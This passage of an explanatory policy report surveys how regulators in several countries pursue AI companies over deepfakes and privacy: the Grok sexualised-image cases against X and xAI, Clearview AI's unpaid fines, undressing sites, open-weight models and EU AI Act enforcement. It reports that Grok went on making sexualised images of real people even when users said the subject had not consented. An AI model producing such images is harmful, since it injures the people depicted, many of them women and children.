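| Philippines | Child pornography and cybercrime laws | Blocked Grok, 16 January | 22 | Lifted on 21 January |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened proceedings against X, 26 January | 32 | Undecided |
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Searched X's office, 3 February | 40 | Musk missed a hearing in April; prosecutors said they would continue |
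| UK Information Commissioner | Data protection law | Opened investigations into X and xAI, 3 February | 40 | Under investigation |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | EU data protection regulation | Opened an inquiry, 17 February | 54 | Under investigation |
| Jess Asato, a British MP | Data protection and privacy law | Sued xAI, 3 June | 160 | No judgment |
| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Federal privacy law | Found a violation, 11 June | 168 | Finding, but no fine |
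| Oregon and Virginia | Consumer protection law | Sued Musk's companies, 23 November | 333 | Unresolved |

Of the investigators in the table, only Canada's commissioner has reached a finding, and federal privacy law does not let that office issue fines. The authorities that can issue fines have taken longer, probably in part because a company facing a large penalty has a right to see the case against it and respond first.

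Japan had little to threaten X with because its AI law carries no penalties. Its Cabinet Office summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January and gave it written questions, but a week later the minister in charge said that X had not replied. Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, had set X a deadline of 9 January, and Ofcom (2026) records that X met it.

### What made the company change Grok

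X and xAI changed the product twice before any authority had ruled. On 9 January, Grok's account on X stopped making images for non-paying users, but everyone could still use X's "Edit image" button and the separate Grok app. Britain's technology secretary objected that paying users could still make the pictures and wanted an update from Ofcom in "days not weeks", according to nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. On 14 January, xAI announced wider limits on editing pictures of real people.

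In those five days, Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, said all options were on the table when asked about banning X. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Ofcom opened its case, and the British government announced that it would bring a law against creating such images into force. California's attorney general opened an investigation on the day of the second change. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, by the law firm CMS, attributes the change to this mounting pressure. That is a fair reading, but the dates are too close together to show which threat mattered most. Bad publicity and the risk of losing advertisers or app stores may have been enough to prompt the change.

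The Philippine block gives slightly better evidence, because it came two days after the January restrictions. xAI then promised the Philippine authorities that it would remove specific tools, and they lifted the block after five days. The block therefore seems to have led xAI to make a commitment that was not in its earlier announcement. Blocking Grok also required no evidence from abroad, since each government gave orders to internet companies on its own territory. The blocks affected everyone in those countries who used Grok for something harmless, and Indonesia's lasted 22 days.

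The blocks covered the chatbot but left the rest of X online. A British ban would have closed a network that millions of people use for news and politics, so Starmer's threat was larger but harder to carry out than Indonesia's, which the Indonesian government could act on within a day.

### Protection that depends on the user's country

The protections xAI announced in January varied by jurisdiction. The company restricted image editing and blocked users from generating people in revealing clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to *Labour MP Jess Asato sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok deepfake images*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Users can get around a geographic limit with a VPN.

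Even when it works, a block of this kind depends on where the person making the picture is, not where the person in it lives. Suppose a man in a country with no law on fake nudes makes one from a photograph of a woman in Leeds. British law protects her, but the software checks only his location. X may then hide the picture from viewers in Britain, but people elsewhere can still see it.

British law allows this outcome. Ofcom says that the Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people see in other countries, and that there are ways to protect people in Britain without doing so. This limit addresses the complaint that Britain wants to censor the world, but it means the woman in Leeds is protected only inside Britain.

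The restrictions also failed to block some images where they did apply. In early February Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people, even when the user warned that the subject had not consented. In March xAI limited Grok's image generator to paying subscribers on its website and app as well. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit material was still on the platform. Hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones, and neither report measured how many images Grok was making. The restrictions did not solve the problem, but the number of new images could still have fallen a great deal.

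Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation, reports a more systematic test. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers used accounts and devices the regulator controlled to examine how X and Grok behaved. Ofcom has not yet published a finding about illegal images.

### One product, several laws

Ofcom cannot investigate all of Grok. The Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share material with each other and services that search the web. The Act applies to Grok's pictures on X because other users see them there, but on the separate Grok app a user deals only with the chatbot. Ofcom (2026) concluded in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the app. It could at most examine whether the app kept children away from pornography.

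That gap comes from the Act, not from borders. Parliament could have given Ofcom the power but wrote the Act around social networks and search engines. The Information Commissioner partly fills the gap, because data protection law applies to any use of a real person's photograph, whether or not anyone else sees the result. Its investigation covers X and xAI, including how they developed Grok. A British victim's complaint about one picture may therefore concern two regulators, each with authority over a different aspect of it. The police may also be involved, because creating or requesting an intimate image without consent has been a crime in Britain since 6 February.

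The EU has a similar dispute over whether Grok counts as part of X. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X has published three annual reports under the Act. None mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to assess it. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to leave a chatbot out of their reports. If it does not, the Act may cover the posting of the images but apply less to the tool that made them. The EU's separate ban on nudification tools, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, covers such tools directly.

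In the United States, Oregon and Virginia took a different route and sued Musk's AI companies over their own conduct, probably because federal law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about safeguards, and Oregon also alleges that offering Grok with weak safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). Virginia's complaint calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature" and cites a "spicy mode" that the company had marketed.

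xAI says that "bad actors" misused Grok, that it promptly tightened protections, and that the users should face prosecution. It acted on that view in July, when it sued a man for using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. The company treats Grok as the offender's tool, while the states treat it as the unlawful product.

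Some authorities are also pursuing the users. Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images by 3 March, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. Each investigation requires a suspect, a device and often a foreign company's records, so police face the usual obstacles. Changing the product can stop thousands of users at once, including those the police would never identify.

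Victims have also gone to court to hold the company responsible. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March for an order banning Grok from producing such images. Asato went to the High Court in England after users responded to her criticism of Grok with fakes of her, including a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". She wants damages, a formal acknowledgment that what happened was illegal, and an order against further illegal conduct. Her claim can cover conduct that Ofcom cannot investigate. But a victim has to find and pay a lawyer and be willing to discuss the pictures in court, which few of the people in several million images will do.

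### Washington's objections

The US Justice Department's clearest intervention for X concerns an earlier case. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its blue checkmarks could mislead users. The following September the department asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X and Musk in seeking to annul the decision, according to its *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The State Department had already imposed visa bans on a former EU commissioner closely associated with the Act and on four campaigners, including the head of CCDH. When Starmer raised the possibility of banning X, a member of Congress called for sanctions against Britain if it went ahead.

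The free-speech case against foreign regulation deserves consideration regardless of Musk's interest in it. A platform that may lose 6 or 10 percent of its turnover for leaving up illegal posts, and usually loses nothing for deleting legal ones, has a reason to delete too much. It may also find it cheaper to apply the strictest large market's rules everywhere, which would subject Americans to speech rules written by governments they cannot vote out. France's investigation illustrates the worry because it covers Holocaust denial as well as sexual images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Holocaust denial is a crime in France but protected by the US constitution, so American officials who helped investigate the images might also be helping France investigate speech that is legal in the United States.

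Regulators reply that a company selling a service in a country must follow that country's laws, as in any other industry. Ofcom adds that it judges whether platforms' systems are adequate and does not tell them which posts or accounts to take down. In *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), a Commission spokesperson said that protecting its citizens by law was the EU's "sovereign right" and that the court would decide.

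The free-speech objection is weak when applied to the Grok images themselves, because American federal law also bans child sexual abuse material and, since 2025, has made it a crime to publish an intimate deepfake of a real person without consent. The objection is stronger against some remedies. Blocking all of X to stop one feature would also block a great deal of lawful speech, and Ofcom accepts this in saying it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely.

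Brett Shumate, who heads the Justice Department's Civil Division, also argued that the Commission was trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That argument is hard to maintain for X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish subsidiary that provides X in Europe, but more plausible for the American parent company and Musk, who have also challenged the decision.

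Washington's position could affect access to evidence as well as fines. A Paris prosecutor can search a Paris office, but foreign authorities normally need mutual legal assistance (MLA) to compel xAI to hand over records in California. The request would go to the Justice Department, which is backing X in Luxembourg. Musk's absence in April had a simpler cause, since France could not compel someone in the United States to attend.

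American authorities are divided over X. The Justice Department supports the company abroad, but Oregon and Virginia are suing it, and 35 state attorneys general had asked xAI in January to stop the images. Democratic attorneys general brought both suits and the federal administration is Republican, so the division may be as much about party politics as about law.

### Why the known defendant did not bring a quick decision

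Ofcom's investigation has been open for almost eleven months. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), if the regulator finds reasonable grounds, it must issue a provisional notice with its evidence and let the company reply in full before deciding. In October it set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content so that it could concentrate on illegal content. It had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography, a fault unrelated to the Grok reports that had prompted the case, and X fixed this when told.

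The Commission's record suggests a longer wait. The investigation behind the €120 million fine took two years. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding in a case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram 31 months after proceedings began. At that pace, the Grok case would reach the same stage in about August 2028. Vergnolle points to intense American pressure on European regulators, but the Commission has been slow in other cases too, so the timing doesn't show whether pressure has delayed this one.

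Borders explain little of this delay. Virginia has full power over an American company in its own courts, yet it sued 333 days after the images began to spread. The Commission has power over X in 27 countries. The police in the bookkeeper's case would spend most of their time waiting for a reply from abroad, whereas the Grok investigators have spent much of theirs on work that a domestic case would also require.

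Part of that work is finding out what the product did. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that "until we got into the investigation, we did not know", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The company holds the records showing which safeguards it had, when it changed them and what its staff knew. Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information within about a week of opening the case and has sent more since.

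A rich defendant can also contest each step. Cheshire described a court hearing in which Ofcom's head of legal and one other lawyer faced 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. The three companies lost a challenge to Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation (Law360, *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*), but Ofcom still had to spend time defending the demands.

A provider being solvent and known should help regulators more when they collect fines than at earlier stages. By October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines under the Act, worth over £7 million, but only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that most of the fined providers were small and based overseas (Griffiths, 2026). He expects larger firms to be more likely to pay and to have British assets that bailiffs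 could seize.

A fine imposed years later may deter other companies, but it cannot undo the harm done in the first two weeks. CCDH's 11-day count ended four days before Ofcom opened its case. Griffiths told the committee that an interim court order needs almost as much evidence as a final one, and suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom require urgent action from a company directly. Critics who fear censorship would have good reason to object to an order issued before the evidence is gathered. But a power to suspend one image tool for a few weeks, with a quick appeal to a judge, would put much less lawful speech at risk than the ban on X that British ministers discussed in January.

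## What can a regulator do when the AI company is not in its territory?

Most of the providers that have ignored Ofcom's fines are small and overseas, so Ofcom has no property to seize. Canada would find the seller of the bookkeeper's face-swapping tool just as hard to reach. A regulator in this position can ask a foreign court to collect its penalty, which seldom works, or it can act on people and firms the company depends on.

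### Why a fine stops at the border

Courts routinely enforce foreign judgments that compensate a victim, but they generally won't enforce a punishment payable to a foreign state. If a German firm wins damages from a Texas firm for breaking a contract, a Texas court will normally make the Texas firm pay. *The Penal and Revenue Rules, State Law, and Federal Preemption* describes two long-standing rules under which American courts refuse to enforce other countries' penal and tax laws, or foreign judgments based on them. *Foreign Public Law and the Colour of Comity* (2023) describes a wider exception in common-law countries, which also covers "other public laws".

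American courts apply the rule even when the money is already in the United States. A federal appeals court refused to let Brazil claim $6.8 million that the US government was holding, because Brazil's claim rested on a criminal forfeiture judgment. A court in the Northern Mariana Islands, an American territory, refused to recognise a Korean criminal conviction for the same reason, according to the American Law Institute. Congress has made an exception for forfeiture judgments that the Attorney General approves, but not for privacy or online safety fines.

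The usual defence of the rule against collecting foreign fines is that doing so would use one state's power to carry out another state's policy. *Colour of Comity* treats reciprocity as the only plausible justification, and asks why courts then pay so little attention to how the other country applies the rule. The rule also protects people. Without it, the Thai government could try to collect a fine in Toronto from a critic of its king.

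A victim's damages may be easier to enforce abroad than a regulator's fine. If Jess Asato wins damages against xAI in a London court, she could ask an American court to enforce the award, though xAI could argue that the judgment conflicts with American free-speech protections.

The clearest recent test involves 4chan, an American discussion forum that Ofcom fined £520,000 over its age checks, illegal content assessment and terms of service. 4chan sued Ofcom in Washington, and in September 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case because foreign state bodies have immunity (Curcio (2026), *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). But the judge observed that Ofcom would probably have to collect the fine in the United States, where 4chan could use the protections of American courts. 4chan's lawyer quotes that passage with approval (Byrne (2026), *Ofcom Concedes Defeat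 in the 4chan Case*). In October, Ofcom's chief executive told MPs that if foreign courts get in the way, there will come a point when "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne calls this an admission of defeat, though the statement was conditional.

An unpaid fine can still change what a site does. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), a blog post that quotes the political site Guido Fawkes, reports that providers had paid two of eleven fines, four sites had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. (Ofcom's count of 31 fines probably includes several for the same provider.) Blocking keeps a forum's posts from people in Britain but, like Grok's country limits, does little for someone there whose photograph a foreign user alters.

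### Five countries against Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from the public internet and turns each into a numerical code. A police officer uploads a picture of a suspect and gets back photos of similar faces, with links to their sources. The database holds more than 60 billion images, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb. European regulators ruled that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the faces of people in their countries.

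Clearview has said that it has no office and no customers in the EU. According to heise online's *Clearview*, a company with a European base usually deals with one lead regulator, but if it has no base there, each authority can fine it only on behalf of its own residents. This is why Clearview faces so many separate cases.

| Country | Penalty | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million, 2022 | Consulate in New York got no reply |
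| United Kingdom | £7.5 million, May 2022 | Clearview appealed, and the case is still in court |
| Greece | €20 million, July 2022 | Consulate could not deliver the notice |
| France | €20 million, October 2022, plus €5.2 million, April 2023 | Clearview sent no proof that it had obeyed |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million, 2024 | Clearview did not object, and called the fine unenforceable |

The four EU countries' penalties against Clearview total €95.7 million, and the British fine brings the sum to roughly €105 million at 2022 exchange rates. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), puts it at €107 million. In April 2025 Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators*, a joint investigation with Italy's IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had paid nothing. Six months later noyb still described the company as ignoring the regulators.

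Greece's regulator sent its notice to Clearview through the foreign ministry and the consulate in New York, but the consulate recorded in September 2024 that no representative had come to receive it. The tax authority had nothing in Greece to collect from. A Greek official told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment", and said the purpose of the maximum fine was to name and shame. Lawyers for the Italian state suggested hiring an American law firm, but Clearview could invoke the penal rule in its defense.

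Regulators are also slow to collect fines from companies within their reach. Ireland's data protection regulator has levied about €4.5 billion in fines on companies such as Meta, TikTok and Google, but has collected barely €20 million, less than half of one percent (The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026)). A court has to confirm each fine before the regulator can collect it. Unlike Clearview, these companies have Irish subsidiaries and European revenue, so Ireland can collect if it wins. Clearview has not challenged its fines in the EU, and they remain unpaid.

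### What the British ruling settles

Clearview went to court only in Britain. In 2023 a lower tribunal held that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction, because the company's clients were foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. The official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), gives three main reasons. First, the exemption for state activities covers matters that governments have kept for themselves, and it does not extend to a private supplier. Second, "behavioural monitoring", which brings a foreign company under the law, includes automatically collecting and sorting data for later use, even if no human is watching. Third, the law also covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by its clients.

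The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified. Clearview got permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the Commissioner, argued that only states can claim the protection states enjoy.

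The appeal is about the power to make rules. If the Commissioner wins every remaining stage, Britain will have a valid £7.5 million penalty against a company with no known property there, and will still need an American court to collect it.

Clearview nevertheless has reasons to fight. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, has said that nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is French, so the company cannot delete only French residents' photographs. If that is right, a British order would also affect which faces a detective in Ohio can search, and Americans could fairly object. Regulators answer that Clearview created the problem by collecting everybody's face without asking, and that a company should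 not escape every country's law by mixing all their residents' photographs together.

American claimants have obtained more from Clearview than the Europeans have. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave the people in the company's database a 23 percent stake in Clearview, then worth about $52 million. The claimants sued largely under Illinois's biometric privacy law. Their complaint was similar to the Europeans', but they could bring it in a court whose orders Clearview had to obey.

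Regulators elsewhere have had more success with Clearview's customers. Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the service. Clearview left Canada in July 2020, while privacy commissioners were investigating it, and lost the RCMP, its last client there. The Dutch regulator has warned Dutch organisations that they risk large penalties if they use Clearview. These steps shrink Clearview's market and stop local police from using the service, but they don't remove anyone's face from the database.

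### Undressing sites with hidden owners

Clearview has a known address and a chief legal officer, but the owners of sites and apps that "undress" people in photographs often hide behind shell companies. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most popular sites under California's law against unfair business practices. The sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving Californians, and one operator, Briver LLC, had agreed to pay $100,000 and to stay out of the business.

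That is a good result for a city government, and it cost far less than a criminal investigation in several countries would have. But a site that blocks users in California still works in Nevada, and an anonymous owner can open another under a new name. The suit also let the city demand records from hosts and payment firms, which may be the only ones that know who owns the sites.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warned a British company in September 2025 that its undressing services broke Australian rules. About 100,000 Australians visited them each month, and pupils had used them to make images of schoolmates. By late November the company had withdrawn from Australia. That month Britain's regulator, Ofcom, fined Itai Tech, which ran an undressing site, £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages. The fine was not for the undressing itself, which shows that a regulator may have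 to stretch the law it has. Ofcom (2026) has since told platforms they have only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Clothoff has been harder to stop. In 2023 boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used it to make fake nudes of more than 20 girls. Reporters at the *Guardian* linked the app to two people in Belarus and found that payments went through a company registered in London that appeared to be a front. In October 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the named operator, a company in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italians' data. The same month a New Jersey teenager, helped by a Yale Law School clinic, sued over a fake nude that a classmate had made when she was 14. Her lawyers had trouble serving the papers. The app had left the main app stores by then, but anyone could still use it through its website or a Telegram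 bot.

MrDeepFakes was the largest site for sexual deepfake videos. Researchers from Stanford and the University of California, San Diego found 43,000 videos there in late 2023, depicting 3,800 people and viewed more than 1.5 billion times. No regulator had managed to close the site, but it shut down in May 2025 when a critical service provider withdrew. The site announced that the withdrawal was permanent and that it had lost data, but it never named the provider or its reason. Congress had just passed a law against publishing such images, so the provider may have been worried about liability, but a commercial dispute is equally possible.

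Around the time MrDeepFakes closed, Bellingcat, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and two Danish newsrooms identified a pharmacist near Toronto as a central figure in running it. Because he was in Canada, police there could have acted sooner if the Criminal Code had clearly covered what the site published, but, as with the man in Halifax, it did not yet do so.

Anthony Rotondo, one of the site's users, posted deepfakes of Australian women while living in the Philippines. He told eSafety that its removal notice meant nothing to him because he was not an Australian resident. He then flew to Brisbane, where police arrested him, and in September 2025 a court ordered him to pay A$343,500. As with the French officer on the Lotus, Australia could compel him only once he arrived.

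### Acting on whoever is within reach

These cases suggest a rough comparison of the measures available. The speeds are judgements based on how long such steps have usually taken.

| Measure | Reach | Speed | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a site | Local users without a VPN | Days to weeks after an order | Can cut off lawful sites too |
| Removal from app stores | People who install apps, but not users of websites or bots | Days | Two companies decide what most people can install |
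| Ending payments or hosting | The operator anywhere in the world | Days | Lawful businesses can lose service without a hearing |
| Required legal representative | Companies willing to appoint one | Months | Small lawful firms may leave the market |
| Liability for local users and deployers | Anyone in the country who uses the tool | Months to years per case | Many offenders are children |
| Liability for directors | Directors who travel or whose country will extradite them | Years | Governments can threaten staff over speech |

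Blocking can be very fast, as when Indonesia blocked Grok within weeks. But blocking a small site by its internet address can also cut off unrelated sites, because thousands may share the addresses of one large delivery network. Since 2025 Spanish internet companies, acting on court orders against pirated football, have repeatedly cut off unrelated businesses that use the American network Cloudflare. In July 2025 the publication *Indicator* examined 85 undressing sites and found that 62 relied on Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or delivery. Blocking a site by its domain name is more precise, but the owner can register a new name in minutes.

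Regulators may do better to approach the few American companies that serve 62 of the 85 sites. Those companies could make the sites slower, less secure or unavailable everywhere at once, without a treaty. Losing card payments would also hurt the sites, which *Indicator* estimated earned up to $36 million a year. Operators respond by disguising the payments or taking cryptocurrency, which probably loses them casual customers but not determined ones.

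App stores have similar control over phone apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 undressing apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. After it published the list, Apple removed 28 and Google suspended 31. Both companies had allowed the apps despite their own rules, so regulators cannot assume that a store already enforces its rules. Governments can also use app removal for censorship. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' staff in Russia.

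American politics complicates pressure on intermediaries. *4chan refuses to pay UK Online Safety Act fines* reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Amazon and Cloudflare, warning that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government might break US law. Two bills in Congress would let Americans sue foreign regulators over demands for such censorship, according to Tsai. A company that drops an undressing site runs little risk from this, since publishing intimate deepfakes is also a crime in the United States, but dropping a forum like 4chan at Britain's request could be riskier.

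### Somebody to receive the order

Several laws, including the EU's rules on evidence orders, try to solve the problem in advance by requiring foreign companies to appoint a legal representative. But a company can ignore the requirement. Clearview never appointed a representative, although EU data protection law required it to. According to the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, the Dutch regulator counted this as a separate violation. A fine for that violation is no easier to collect than any other.

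Newer laws give the representative a larger role. The EU's Digital Services Act lets authorities hold the representative itself liable for the platform's failures. The EU's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to appoint a representative. Foreign providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must also appoint one, but the duties for those systems do not start until December 2027. If a provider breaks its obligations, its representative must resign and tell the authorities. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign providers to name a domestic agent and sets a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for those that do not.

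The requirement to appoint a local representative works on companies that want to stay in the market. A representative who may have to answer for a client will ask questions before taking it on, which spares the regulator some of the checking. The developer of an undressing app won't look for a representative, and no reputable firm would accept it as a client. But its failure to appoint one is easy to prove, and could give a court a simple reason to order a block. The cost falls mainly on small, honest developers abroad, who have to pay a representative before they have earned anything in the country.

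Authorities can hold local users liable without foreign cooperation. A Spanish youth court gave 15 of the children in the Almendralejo case a year's probation. That may deter other pupils, but it did not reduce Clothoff's income, and few people would want to base a policy on prosecuting schoolchildren. Liability is more suitable when the user is an institution, such as the Swedish police, with a budget and lawyers who can understand a warning.

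### Directors who travel

Even when a company has no foreign assets, its directors can lose their freedom to travel. The chair of the Dutch regulator argues that directors are already liable if they know of a violation, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI*. The regulator has been investigating whether this applies to Clearview's directors, though heise online notes that their liability is contested. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Austrian law makes some privacy violations crimes, so prosecutors could use criminal procedures across the EU, and executives could face arrest if they visited. Neither the investigation nor the complaint has led to a known penalty.

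The best evidence that arresting a foreign company's executives can change its behavior comes from Telegram. French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, when his plane landed near Paris in August 2024, as part of an investigation into crime on the service. A month later Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. It had previously done so only in terrorism cases, despite years of complaints. But governments with worse courts than France's can make the same threat, and a director who fears arrest in Moscow or Bangkok may hand over a dissident's address.

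### Models that anyone can download

All of these measures depend on somebody still providing the service. The publisher of an open-weight model releases its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. Even if a regulator then sanctions or closes the publisher, every copy will keep working. In August 2024 the AI company Runway removed its official copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but people kept downloading copies that other users had already made. The AI Act also exempts most open-source models from the duty to appoint a representative, so European regulators may have nobody to contact about them.

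Downloaded models play a large part in sexual image abuse. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models that people had adapted to imitate an identifiable person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96 percent of the models depicted women. Making a model took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The number of downloads doesn't measure the number of abusive images, because some people never use a model, others make thousands of pictures with it, and some of the pictures will be harmless.

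The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, reported in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed to generate abuse images of children and work offline, with no chance of detection. It found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. San Francisco's complaint against several undressing sites said that they also ran on adapted versions of open-source image generators, so closing one removes a convenient website but leaves the technology available.

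Nobody has measured what share of AI-generated sexual images comes from downloaded models. A substantial share may come from hosted services, as the Grok images did. Grok's users needed no skill or special computer, so strict control of hosted services would stop many casual offenders, even if it did nothing about people who run a model at home.

Websites that share models can still limit access to them. Most of the models Hawkins and colleagues found were on one American site, Civitai. In May 2025 it banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies, but its card processor dropped it anyway. The news site *404 Media* reported that July that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face within weeks. Those were a small part of the collection, so the ban probably made most of the models harder to find. It could not affect copies that people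 had already saved. In February 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime to possess an AI tool designed to create child sexual abuse material, which would let police charge someone who had saved such a tool if they could find the computer it was on.

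## Who enforces AI laws inside the European Union and the United States?

Clearview and the undressing sites could ignore regulators because they kept nothing in the regulators' territory. OpenAI, Google and most other large AI developers have offices and paying customers in both the European Union and the United States, so each can compel them, but neither gives that power to a single authority. In the EU, 27 national governments and a central office share enforcement of one AI law. The United States has no general federal AI law, so states have written their own, and the federal government has been trying to stop them.

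### Brussels and the national authorities

The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission and national authorities. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as GPT or Gemini, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build products on. Each country's market surveillance authority, which checks products and can restrict them, handles most AI systems sold there. A system is a finished product, such as software that ranks job applicants. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

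The AI Office also supervises AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model. That covers ChatGPT and Grok, but a hiring tool that an Italian start-up built on OpenAI's model would fall under the Italian authority. If the tool gave biased results because of the model, the authority could ask the AI Office for relevant information, and the Office would have 30 days to answer, far less than a request for mutual legal assistance (MLA) usually takes.

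Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Many missed the deadline, and most later missed the one for the law on evidence orders. Spain created a new agency, while Ireland divided the work among fifteen existing bodies. The Act requires governments to give these authorities enough money and skilled staff but sets no minimum. The number of countries that have named an authority is therefore a poor guide to how many could enforce the Act against a company like Meta.

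### How one country's restriction spreads

Suppose the Dutch authority decides that an app violates one of the AI Act's prohibitions. It orders the developer to fix or withdraw the app within 15 working days at most. If the developer does nothing, the authority bans the app in the Netherlands and notifies the Commission and the other 26 countries. If none of them objects in time, the Dutch ban counts as justified, and every other country must restrict the app too. If one objects, the Commission decides whether the ban is justified.

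| Stage | Time limit for a banned practice | Time limit for other breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fixes or withdraws the system | 15 working days | 15 working days |
| Other countries or the Commission may object | 30 days from the notification | 3 months from the notification |
| Commission decides, if somebody objects | 60 days from the notification | 6 months from the notification |

The Dutch ban would apply across the EU about seven weeks after the first order, or about twelve weeks if somebody objected. These time limits don't cover the investigation before the order, which has been the slow part for the regulators pursuing Grok. The Commission can overrule a restriction it finds unjustified, which protects developers from one government's mistake.

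This procedure could have saved work in the Clearview case, where four EU countries each investigated and fined the same company. But every country has to carry out the restriction itself, so an app could stay available in any country whose national authority exists in law but does not function.

### The ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The EU added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which covers realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexual activity. It also covers tools that make child sexual abuse material. Because the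 ban applies to anything a system "generates or manipulates", it avoids the weakness of laws that protect only a "visual recording".

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" can also apply to general-purpose image generators. It covers tools designed to make nudified images and tools that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent their creation, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Oregon and Virginia have made a similar complaint about Grok's safeguards under older consumer laws. But the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI privately, so a schoolboy who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph would probably still be dealt with under criminal law.

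The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that national authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and that victims can complain to them or go to court themselves. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Indicator* estimated that the 85 undressing sites it examined might together earn roughly €35 million a year, but authorities cannot collect a fine if they can't find the owner.

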